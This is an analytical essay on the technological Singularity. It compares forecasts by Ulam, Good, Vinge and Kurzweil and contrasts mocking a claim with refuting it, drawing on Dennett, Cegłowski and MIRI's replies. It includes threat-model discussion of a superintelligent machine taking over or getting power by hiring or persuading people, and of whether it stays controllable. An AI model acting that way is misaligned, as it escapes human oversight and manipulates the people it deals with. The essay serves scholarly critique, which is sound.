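# Ridicule and serious study: how to judge the Singularity and other mocked forecasts

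## What "the Singularity" means

The technological Singularity is a predicted turning point after which machine intelligence, or human intelligence enhanced by technology, changes human affairs beyond recognition. Mathematicians, computer scientists, inventors and novelists have discussed versions of it since the 1950s. They disagree about what would cause it, when it would come, how long it would take and whether it would be desirable. Many researchers have ignored the idea or made fun of it. Critics call it the "rapture of the nerds", a phrase that *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) quotes as typical of the mockery.

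The Singularity is a speculative forecast, a claim about the future that past cases and direct evidence do little to settle. Such forecasts are hard to prove and easy to laugh at, so it helps to distinguish three ways a critic might respond. Dismissal means setting a claim aside without saying which of its premises is false. Refutation means showing that the claim is false, or that the argument for it fails at a stated step. Analysis means splitting the claim into parts that people can support, attack or measure separately.

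The difference matters because ridicule can affect what gets studied. The philosopher David Chalmers thought it strange that academics had paid so little attention to an event that would be among the most important in history. In *The Singularity* (2010), he observed that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the workshops of one independent institute, and he suggested that perhaps the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put academics off. Eden went further and complained that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate itself. Neither of them measured the effect, and Eden was writing for a think tank devoted to the subject. Still, scholars with careers to protect probably care whether their colleagues laugh at their topic.

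### Four predictions under one name

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea, which is older than the word, to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

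The term comes from Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. If this is a prediction, it gives no date and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men used the word. Later writers have based a great deal on this one remembered sentence, which appears in a passage about whether future generations would go on caring about science.

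The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism that he called an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good predicted that people would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition makes his forecast less optimistic, but Chalmers and Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never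 Be Near*, both stop quoting him just before it.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman minds. He used it in a 1983 opinion article and then at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. There he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, Vinge gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence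 essential to the idea.

Vinge's paper is more careful than his reputation as a prophet of the inevitable, which is how Fisher and Severini read him. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because the competitive advantage is too large for any ban to hold. But he also wrote, "Maybe it won't happen at all", and described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the world would end up with very powerful computers that never "wake up".

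The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made the idea famous. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) has a chapter on his theory of technological evolution and a section on setting a date. In the book's accompanying Q&A, Kurzweil predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and that technical progress will be too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but called this "just the precursor". He also expected people to have merged with their technology by 2045, partly through tiny robots in the brain.

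### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's date depends on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process yields more capable methods, which the next stage uses to go faster. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. But a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, and Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves that adds up to steady exponential growth. Kurzweil grants that nobody can predict which company or design will win. He compares the situation to a gas, whose overall behaviour is easy to predict even though predicting the path of one molecule is hopeless.

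The numbers that follow are enormous. Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can roughly recover his figure by crediting each decade with the rate it ends on:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If the rate grows smoothly through each decade instead, the total is nearer 15,000. This difference matters little compared with the lack of an agreed measure of a "year of progress". People can look up the price of a computation, which has fallen exponentially for a long time. Getting from that trend to the Singularity requires two further assumptions, that information technology will come to underlie everything of value and that more computation brings more intelligence. Walsh, a computer scientist, rejects the second, borrowing Vinge's example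 of a dog that would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster.

The year 2045 is also a weak choice because, as AI Impacts' commentary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, nothing obvious should happen when new hardware reaches a billion times the power of all human minds. If machines match people around 2030, that should already be disruptive enough.

### What the accounts have in common

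Faced with so many versions, a reader might suspect that the word means nothing. Eden came to a different view after years of organising conferences and editing a volume on the subject. He found that all the careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three components:

- *Superintelligence*: minds so far beyond ours that ordinary measures such as IQ tests stop being informative.
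- *Acceleration*: growth at an increasing pace in some quantity, which might be intelligence, computation per dollar, economic output or energy use.
- *Discontinuity*: a turning point in history, lasting anywhere from hours to decades, beyond which we cannot foresee events. The metaphor is a black hole, whose interior no outside observer can see.

Ulam's sentence, often cited as the origin of the Singularity idea, describes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, so it is arguably not an instance of the idea. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson, a critic of the Singularity, accepts that change is accelerating and that something smarter than us may be the next evolutionary step. He rejects only the discontinuity, denying that this step would matter more than earlier jumps in complexity.

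Eden also distinguishes two scenarios that are both called the Singularity. In one, software becomes superintelligent, which writers usually describe as dangerous. In the other, people become superintelligent by enhancing their own minds, which writers usually describe as wonderful, with disease and ageing gone. Vinge had called the second route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier. Eden blames much of the muddle in the press on confusion between the two. Jokes about killer robots, for example, are about a different prediction from jokes about rich men hoping to live forever.

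Chalmers sorted the meanings along another line. In a loose sense, "singularity" covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense it refers to a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict sense sounds absurd, but there is a simple calculation behind it. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves machines running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

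2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The laws of physics forbid fitting infinitely many doublings into four years, as Chalmers says. Kurzweil's curves do not imply this either, since exponential growth never reaches infinity. Walsh shows the difference with two functions. The function 1/(1 − *t*) goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, while 2 to the power *t* is finite at every moment.

The core sense, as Chalmers calls it, is more modest. It is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines until they are far more intelligent than we are, whether or not anything goes to infinity. It includes no date. When Chalmers set out an argument for it, he allowed that it might take centuries and that a disaster or a deliberate halt might prevent it. So the objection that nothing in nature grows forever refutes only the strict sense.

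### A ladder of claims

The most useful thing to do with a bundle like this is to take it apart. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) did so with three separate claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that the result could be ruinous or hugely beneficial depending on whether people control it. For judging ridicule, a longer ladder works better, running from the weakest claim to the strongest:

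1. Machines may one day match people intellectually.
2. Those machines may then improve themselves.
3. The improvement may be fast.
4. All this will happen by about 2045.
5. It is humanity's destiny.

Each of the first four claims includes the ones before it, so none can be more probable than its predecessor. The claim about destiny doesn't include all the earlier ones, since someone could believe in a destiny with no date. It goes last because, if it is true, nothing can prevent the outcome. These claims cover only the machine scenario. For enhanced humans, the first claim would be that people may one day greatly extend their own intelligence.

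The claim that the Singularity is our destiny is the easiest to attack. Fisher and Severini show how Kurzweil, who used the word "destiny" himself, stretched his law back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. Many critics call this religion. If they are right, the history of the cosmos has no built-in direction toward computers, but engineers might or might not be able to build a machine as clever as an engineer. Vinge's claim that the Singularity is inevitable is easier to defend because it relies only on human competition. A nuclear war could prove that claim false too, without showing that intelligent machines are impossible.

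When a forecast misses its date, that should also somewhat lower confidence in the weaker claim that the event will happen eventually. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had forecast, which refuted his forecast as dated but not the undated claim. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that machines will match people eventually, and 40% likely that they will do so by 2045. If no machine has done so by then, the chance that one eventually will is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 67%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The more strongly someone expected success by the date, the more a miss should lower their confidence in the undated claim, though that claim can still be more likely than not.

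The claim about speed can also be wrong on its own. Walsh, an AI researcher, accepts a good part of the Singularity story. He predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that it would lead to runaway self-improvement. One of his arguments is that improvements may shrink. If the first round of self-improvement adds half of the original intelligence, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, the machine can keep improving forever without ever reaching double its original intelligence. Machines could then match people and improve themselves without an intelligence explosion. A headline that reads "AI researcher rejects the Singularity" would be accurate about Walsh, but it would badly mislead readers who took it to mean that he expected machines to stay less intelligent than people.

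Believers can misuse the ladder as easily as mockers can, by treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one. If a machine matched the best human minds tomorrow, that would prove such machines are possible. We would still not know whether its successors would improve quickly, and Kurzweil's cosmic destiny would be no better supported than before.

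## The difference between ridiculing a claim and refuting it

Laughing at a claim does not refute it. But ridicule and refutation are hard to separate in practice, because the most entertaining writers against the Singularity put jokes and objections in the same paragraph, sometimes in the same sentence. Readers may then overrate the objections because they enjoy the jokes, or miss the objections because they resent the jokes.

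### Four moves that fall short

An appeal to ridicule treats a claim as false because it sounds funny. The critic restates the claim in a comic form, and the audience laughs and thinks less of the original. A good comedian could do this to almost any claim, including the true one that whales descend from a four-legged land animal about the size of a dog. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than thirty insults that critics have used against people who worry about advanced AI, including "luddite", "technopanic" and "mental masturbation". A few hint at an objection ("magical thinking" suggests that a mechanism is missing), but they don't state it clearly enough for anyone to check.

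The incredulous stare involves even less, since the critic does not have to say anything. The phrase describes how philosophers reacted to David Lewis's modal realism, the view that whatever might have happened does happen in some other world. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, explains that on this view there are worlds where donkeys talk and pigs fly, and those animals are as concrete as ours, though we cannot get to them. When Lewis first defended this, around 1970, many philosophers simply stared. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with some ridicule, without any substantive counterargument. Lewis admitted that he did not know how to refute the stare.

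Lewis did reply to the stare, though, in section 2.8 of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He accepted that disagreeing so sharply with common opinion is a real disadvantage of his theory, but a limited one that the theory's advantages can outweigh, so the stare counts for something but cannot settle the matter. The main advantage is that anyone who accepts the other worlds can use them to explain possibility, and much else that puzzles philosophers, with very few basic notions. Nolan counts this weighing of advantages and disadvantages among Lewis's regular methods.

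Critics can also turn the stare into an objection by asking how anyone could know that another world exists if nothing from it can ever reach us. A modal realist has to answer that question, but a stare gives them nothing specific to answer. The Critic's *In defence of the incredulous stare* defends the stare on the ground that arguing is a practice "with all that this entails". A stare can usefully prompt a speaker to go back and explain, but the speaker still has to guess which step needs explaining.

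Modus tonens is the trick of repeating someone's view back to them in a scornful tone. The philosophers Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse described it in 2008, and its name is a pun on *modus ponens*, the rule of logic that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Aikin explained how it works in an interview, 3:AM's *epistemology and democracy*. Suppose someone says that machines will one day design better machines, and a critic replies, "*Machines* will design *machines*?" The speaker learns that the critic thinks the claim has an obvious flaw, but not what the flaw is, so they have nothing to answer. Often the critic is performing for onlookers who already agree and who come away thinking that the speaker needs educating. Repeating a surprising claim can be fair if the critic wants to check that they heard it correctly and then goes on to object.

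Critics can also explain why people hold a belief without asking whether it is true. Perhaps people believe in the Singularity because they fear death, or because the belief brings in donations. Concluding from such an explanation that the belief is false is called the genetic fallacy. Still, the explanation may show that the believers' conviction is no evidence that the belief is true.

### Dennett's urban legend

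The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes three of these moves in the opening paragraph of a short essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He defines the Singularity as the moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over the world, which makes takeover part of the definition. He then explains why the idea spreads by pointing to its appeal. It has the marks of an urban legend, a little scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. He compares it to the story that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die, and adds "Wow", which is plain ridicule. He remarks that after decades of hype one might expect people to regard the Singularity as a joke, then lists Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Chalmers as "illustrious converts" and asks how we can fail to take it seriously. Finally, he uses modus tonens on the other side's main practical argument,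 that it is prudent to prepare however distant the event may be. He repeats the argument with added talk of barricades and harbingers of catastrophe.

Dennett doesn't deny any premise of the argument for preparing early. That argument might be bad, perhaps because nobody can usefully prepare for something a thousand years away, but he doesn't say so.

The rest of the essay is much better. Dennett worries that people will hand control to machines that cannot think, and that each step will seem sensible. We already leave arithmetic to calculators and navigation to GPS, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic system may risk a malpractice suit. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as people keep up their own skills and do not imagine that the machines understand more than they do. Eliza, an early chat program, showed how readily people credit a machine with understanding. He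 also thinks people depend on the internet so heavily that a crash could lead them to destroy society within days.

Dennett concludes that "the real danger" is clueless machines with too much authority, not superior machines that seize it. But both dangers could be real, and a society that had handed control to clueless machines would presumably find it harder to resist clever ones. His argument is about priorities, because he thinks the danger from clueless machines is much closer, needs no further breakthroughs, and gets less attention because of alarm about the Singularity. These claims could be investigated, and he might well be right, but that would not make the Singularity any less likely.

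### Jokes with a claim inside

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski is funnier than Dennett and also more thorough. His 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words, responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same name warns that an intelligence explosion could be disastrous. Before attacking Bostrom's argument, Cegłowski states its premises, which he could have skipped if he only wanted laughs. They are that minds exist, the brain is ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible (some perhaps far more intelligent than ours), and computers can still get much faster. The argument also assumes that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and would want to improve itself, which it could do repeatedly.

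Cegłowski phrases his objections as jokes, but most of them contain a claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered him point by point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

| The joke | The claim inside it | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier. | Intelligence alone gives little power over other creatures, especially without a body. | A machine with an internet connection could hire someone, and people, unlike cats, respond to words. |
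| The Australian army lost a war against emus in the 1930s. | Less intelligent creatures can frustrate well-armed people. | Repeated contests favour the side that adapts. People went from clubbing rats to poisoning them. |
| The smartest person he ever met lay around playing video games. | A very intelligent machine may have no ambition to improve itself. | Companies have reasons to build ambitious machines, and maximising something is easier to specify than laziness. |
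| Nobody becomes the greatest neurosurgeon by operating on their own brain. | Minds may be too interconnected to improve piece by piece. | A program can patch itself, or copy itself and change the copy. |
| We would have to change an AI's diapers for decades. | Intelligence takes years of contact with the world. | Machines can pool experience. A year of British health service data might equal 50,000 years of one doctor's. |

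Each joke is an objection to a specific claim, so the two sides can make progress. The cat joke mostly fails, because a machine can get what it needs from people by paying or persuading them. The brain surgery joke is a stronger objection. MIRI's example of self-improvement is a program that finds a faster way to do its multiplications, which is a single gain. Cegłowski had asked for something a machine could improve repeatedly to get better at improving itself. They still disagree, but now about whether gains build on one another, which people can investigate. The doctor example is weaker than it looks, because a machine that reads 50,000 years of records cannot go back and try a different treatment. The roommate joke is an objection to a stronger claim than Bostrom made. As MIRI points out, he said only that self-improvement would help with many different goals, not that every intelligent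 system will want to improve itself.

Other parts of the talk only mock. Cegłowski gives the conclusion of Bostrom's argument the heading "RAAAAAAR!" He also imagines a joke-telling robot that improves itself over a weekend until everyone who hears it dies laughing, and then flies off to find other species to amuse. He calls the story a caricature and says he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against the argument. A parody can refute an argument if it has the same form and leads from true premises to a plainly false conclusion. But this parody mainly repeats Bostrom's argument in a ridiculous form, and he would probably accept its conclusion, since he argues that a powerful machine could be deadly even if its goal were as silly as making paper clips.

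Cegłowski also thinks that believing in superintelligence makes programmers grandiose and gives rich men an excuse to seize power, so that they can fix the world before AI breaks it. He may be right, and these effects would be worth knowing about, but they have no bearing on whether machines will surpass us. MIRI makes a similar point about the physicist Leo Szilard, whose temperament would be a poor guide to how much to spend on nuclear security.

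Like Dennett, Cegłowski fears distraction, and would rather people worried about surveillance and the biases that careless programmers build into automated systems. MIRI instead expects attention to one danger to draw attention to related ones, but neither side measured anything to support its view.

### Arguing with films

Critics sometimes deny a premise that their opponents never asserted. Eden complains that they often attack the plots of films. In *The Terminator* a malevolent machine sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden reports that nearly all careful accounts of the Singularity reject such plots and warn instead about machines that are indifferent to us. Hunters, for example, wiped out the sea mink without wanting it to go extinct. A critic who explains why computers will not hate us may refute the films, but does not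 address the danger these writers describe. This is the straw man fallacy, which Aikin observes need not involve any formal error.

It is hard to say how common this is. Eden cites two press articles for his most serious charge, that critics have attributed film plots to writers who disowned them. He also uses name-calling himself when he hopes that the debate will not fall to "opinionated philistines".

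Films are sometimes relevant, however. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, from about 2014, goes through several famous stories and finds that their writers skip the scene in which the machine becomes intelligent. In *The Terminator* the system just "got smart". The article argues that forecasters make the same omission, because they assume that enough processing power will somehow produce intelligence and never explain how. This is a proper objection because it identifies a missing step, and it applies best to forecasts that rely on hardware trends. It was also reasonable to bring up fiction when discussing Vinge, who cited science fiction stories in his own paper.

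But the same article suggests that powerful people may ignore the Singularity because a science fiction writer proposed it. This explains the idea by its origin, and the origin is wrong, because the statistician I. J. Good had already described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

### The comparison with religion

"Rapture of the nerds" is a joke about the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. An article in Popular Science used a version of the phrase and ended by calling belief in the Singularity a kind of faith. But the article also says that machine sentience may be possible, and it makes three objections that don't depend on the religious comparison. One is that earlier AI forecasts failed badly. Another is that building superhuman machines requires understanding the human brain, which nobody does. Dennett held almost the reverse, that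 AI's recent successes had come largely from turning away from human thought. Readers can weigh these two critics against each other only because both made specific claims.

The remaining objection comes from Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, who told the magazine that AI was not moving towards general ability and that engineers were just building better specialised systems. That was a fair description at the time, but language models that write poems, computer programs and business letters have since made it look wrong. The phrase "rapture for nerds" makes no prediction, so no development in AI could make it look wrong.

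In Cegłowski's comparison with religion, the AI is all-powerful and all-knowing, and believers must act at once and need money. He counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to make us immortal. Eden lists Diane Proudfoot, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello among the scholars who also view the Singularity as a religious idea. The Bringsjords and Bello called their 2013 chapter *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*, meaning that people hold the belief on faith and not because of evidence. That charge concerns the believers' reasons, so it could be fair even if the Singularity happens.

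The comparison to religion suits Kurzweil's talk of cosmic destiny but suits Chalmers's Singularity much less, since it has no date and a disaster could prevent it. The comparison is also too broad. Cegłowski describes the AI as God if all goes well and the Devil if it does not, so hope and fear both count as religious. By that standard, someone who warned of nuclear war in 1960 and asked for donations would also count as religious. MIRI replies that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and the results.

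There is a serious argument inside the comparison, though. Suppose that people long for a saviour so much that they would believe in the Singularity whether or not it was coming. Their belief would then tell us nothing. One can make this exact with the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Say that a certain programmer has a 30% chance of believing in the Singularity if it is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and learning that she believes should not change anyone's mind. If the figures were 30% and 20%, the ratio would be 1.5. Someone who had thought the Singularity 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9, should then move to

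(1/9) × 1.5 = 1/6, or odds of 1 to 6, which is about 14%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit of this kind of debunking. At most, it can cancel the support that a claim gets from having believers, which returns the claim to the probability it had before anyone counted those believers as evidence.

Ridiculing believers also leaves their arguments unanswered, since we can check an argument without trusting the person who gave it. MIRI illustrates this with two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. They are equally easy to insult, but only the second clown's statement leads to a contradiction, because subtracting 2 from both sides twice gives 0 = 1. Unlike a good objection, which works better against false claims than true ones, an insult works about equally well against either.

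MIRI accepts that an idea's crankish appearance is some evidence against it, but thinks the appearance should count for little once one has heard the arguments. This holds only if the listener can tell good arguments from bad, and Cegłowski doubts that he can. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. If false stories persuade him as easily as true ones, his conviction is no evidence that a story is true, and he is right to discount it. MIRI's view seems right for a short proof in arithmetic, but much less clearly right for a long chain of reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

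### Sceptics have motives too

Anyone who dismisses belief in the Singularity by pointing to believers' motives should expect their own doubts to be dismissed the same way. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that many AI researchers and executives cannot judge the risks fairly because their careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI without obstruction. He compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He adds that the prospect of superintelligence may threaten people's sense of their own worth, giving them another reason to reject the idea.

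By the same test, if these people would doubt the danger whether or not it was real, their doubt is not evidence of safety, but any arguments they give still need an answer. A company that sells AI has a reason to call its products safe, but it has just as good a reason to say that they will soon be astonishing. A financial motive therefore explains denial of the danger better than denial that superhuman machines are coming, and it explains very little about the views of a philosopher like Dennett.

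Yampolskiy also discounts two other groups of sceptics: outsiders such as psychologists and web developers, and AI researchers who do not specialise in safety. That leaves the people who chose to study the danger. Most of them presumably took it seriously beforehand, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is real.

His list of insults also omits the argument behind "alchemists", a word he takes from Cegłowski's talk. Cegłowski was comparing everyone's understanding of the mind, including his own, to seventeenth-century chemistry. He even defended the alchemists as diligent experimenters who lacked precise enough equipment. He was arguing that people are drawing conclusions about artificial minds too early.

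### Three questions for a critic

A reader who wants to know whether a critic has refuted anything can ask three questions:

1. Which premise does the critic deny?
2. On what ground?
3. What would change the critic's mind?

Dennett argues that the Singularity does not deserve our attention now because another danger is closer, but he does not say what would change his mind. Cegłowski makes clear what he rejects and why when he argues that minds may be too interconnected to improve in pieces. His remarks on alchemy suggest that he would want a theory of the mind comparable to modern chemistry before changing his view. The philosopher David Thorstad, a more systematic sceptic, says which premises of the intelligence explosion he doubts and why.

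Believers should answer the third question too. MIRI lists five propositions and says that giving up any one of them would bring it much closer to Cegłowski's view. One is that computing power can feed a cycle of self-improvement with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. If machines started to improve themselves but each doubling took a decade, MIRI would, by its own account, have to move much closer to his view.

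A critic who cannot find the flaw in an argument may still be right to reject it. Leiter (2024) quotes a passage in which Lewis defends doing so. If a philosopher seems to have proved that motion or time is unreal, Lewis argues, we should conclude that the proof contains a mistake we cannot find, because a mistake is so much more likely than the conclusion. Lewis gives a reason for rejecting the proof, unlike someone who relies on the absurdity heuristic, the habit of treating what sounds absurd as false without further inquiry. Others can dispute his comparison of likelihoods, for instance by asking whether a machine more intelligent than people is really as improbable as a world without motion.

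Cegłowski begins his talk with a case in which critics answered all three questions. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, which releases 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, and most of the air is nitrogen. The physicists at Los Alamos tested the idea instead of laughing at it. They identified the premise that mattered, that the reaction would keep itself going, and calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. A different result would have changed their minds. They could do this, as Cegłowski says, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for intelligence.

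## When a sense of absurdity is a good guide, and when it fails

Most claims that sound absurd are false, so people who reject them on sight are usually right. They don't need to study chemistry to refuse a stranger who asks for a deposit to make gold out of lead. This habit, called the absurdity heuristic, saves time and protects people from swindlers, who need someone to listen to them. But it has also led clever people to laugh at evolution and rockets, so it would be useful to know in advance when it is likely to fail.

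### Why the reaction usually works

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, compared the absurdity heuristic to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. The feeling that something is absurd, such as an egg unscrambling itself or water flowing uphill, sums up a great deal of experience that the person could never list.

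A sense of absurdity is evidence, but its strength depends on how often true claims provoke it too. Suppose that in some subject 90% of false claims sound absurd and only 30% of true ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, so someone who had thought a claim 10% likely should lower that to about 4% on finding that it sounds absurd. Now suppose that 80% of true claims sound absurd as well. The ratio is then 0.8 / 0.9, and the same claim falls only from 10% to about 9%. These numbers are made up, but whatever the real ones are, the heuristic stops working where true claims sound absurd about as often as false ones.

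### Three ways it misleads

Yudkowsky described three circumstances in which a sense of absurdity is a poor guide. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes his description at length in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*.

A sense of absurdity can mislead people when they trust it over a calculation from known laws. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium less than 0.2, so anyone who knows why things float can work out that a helium balloon will rise. But almost everything we let go of falls, so an object that falls upward sounds ridiculous, and many people will not believe the calculation until they see the balloon go up, even though it is the better guide. Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers said in 1913 that he was selling shares on the "absurd and deliberately misleading" claim that the human voice would soon cross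 the Atlantic. Two years later, engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris. Still, the jury that acquitted de Forest convicted some of his business associates, so investors had some reason to suspect a swindle.

People can also let a sense of absurdity override less direct evidence, such as statistics. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that medical spending beyond current levels has no effect on average. Researchers disagree about this, but someone who rejects the supporting studies because medicine obviously cures people has not found a flaw in them.

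The heuristic compares a claim with what people are used to, so it is little help when that is going to change. This remaining circumstance matters most for the Singularity. A Londoner in 1900 would have laughed at the idea of moving a dead woman's heart into a living man, but surgeons did it in 1967. Yudkowsky thinks that the surface details of life are unstable over fifty years or so, while the underlying laws hold. As far as anyone knows, nothing that happened in the twentieth century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850, though they later had to amend the law because nuclear reactions turn a little mass into energy. So a forecast that breaks a well-tested law deserves more suspicion than one that only conflicts with what we are used to.

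None of this makes any particular absurd prediction likely. Imagine 200 of them, each with a 1% chance of coming true, and suppose for simplicity that they are independent. The chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A sensible person would bet against each prediction on the list and still expect the future to contain something absurd. People who argue that the future will be strange, and that the Singularity is strange, have not yet given a reason to expect the Singularity.

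Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" did worse than if they had said "I don't know". Some of his readers replied that he was remembering the absurd things that happened and forgetting the ones that did not. Forecasts are commonly scored by taking the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a perfect score is zero and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Suppose a critic gives each of ten absurd ideas a 1% chance, while a more modest person gives each of them 50%. If one idea comes true, the critic scores about −4.7 and the modest person −6.9, so the critic does better even though he looks foolish. If two come true, the critic drops to −9.3 and does worse. In this example, Yudkowsky would need to show that more than about 15% of the absurd ideas came true.

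So Yudkowsky is right if more than about 15% of the ideas that such critics called absurd came true, but he did not count how many did. He is also right if the critics gave those ideas no chance at all, because their score would be infinitely bad if even one of them came true.

### Where to stop checking

Yudkowsky's conditions help most when somebody has already done the calculation or the study. Alexander wanted to know what to do when nobody has. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi building project he described as a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader worried that he was just relying on the absurdity heuristic.

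Alexander answered that every argument eventually relies on a sense of absurdity. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that by studying other Saudi construction projects, but then he would be assuming that Saudi Arabia has not secretly developed amazing construction technology. He could investigate that too, but would then need another assumption. People have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned them all.

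Alexander thinks that, in practice, a writer should stop arguing at the first point where the audience agrees. Hardly any of his readers thought Neom was a good idea, so he could simply mock it. Mockery doesn't work when the audience is divided. As a young man he read a book that presented studies in favour of extrasensory perception, went looking for rebuttals, and found sceptics who only jeered, which didn't help him. By this standard a writer may joke about the Singularity among friends who all reject it, but not in an article meant to settle whether it will happen.

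Someone thinking alone needs a way to decide when to stop examining a claim, other than what readers will accept. Alexander offers only what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. People can make predictions and keep score. If things they consider 1% likely happen a third of the time, they are stopping too soon. They can reconsider when someone they trust asks them to. They can occasionally investigate something they are sure about, in the hope that somebody will catch the mistakes. They can also ask why the claim came to their attention. If I arbitrarily pick 282,058 out of a million numbers, you can dismiss the idea that a random draw will produce it. Neom deserved more thought because a government had announced it, and Alexander had to explain why a government would spend $500 billion on a bad idea. His explanation was that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to contradict him.

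Keeping score is the best of these suggestions, but it has a serious limit here. People practise on questions that are settled within months or years. Someone could be excellent at those and hopeless about 2100, because the look of everyday life will have had time to change by then. The suggestion about origins is shakier, as Alexander admits, because it comes close to explaining a belief away by its believers' motives. But it does distinguish the intelligence explosion from a number picked at random, because Good gave an argument for it that critics can check for mistakes.

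### The argument from history

Defenders of mocked forecasts often argue that experts have mocked ideas that came true, so similar mockery of the Singularity should not count against it. Three cases come up often, but only one roughly fits this argument.

On 13 January 1920, an editorial-page column in The New York Times mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. The writer claimed that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react", and that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools". Gizmodo reproduces the correction that the newspaper printed on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 set off for the Moon. The writer was no expert, and the column itself mentions that the Smithsonian Institution backed Goddard. The writer was also wrong about the physics, because a rocket moves forward by throwing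 gas backward and does not need air to push on. Newton's laws had settled this in the seventeenth century, so the writer trusted a sense of absurdity over a known law.

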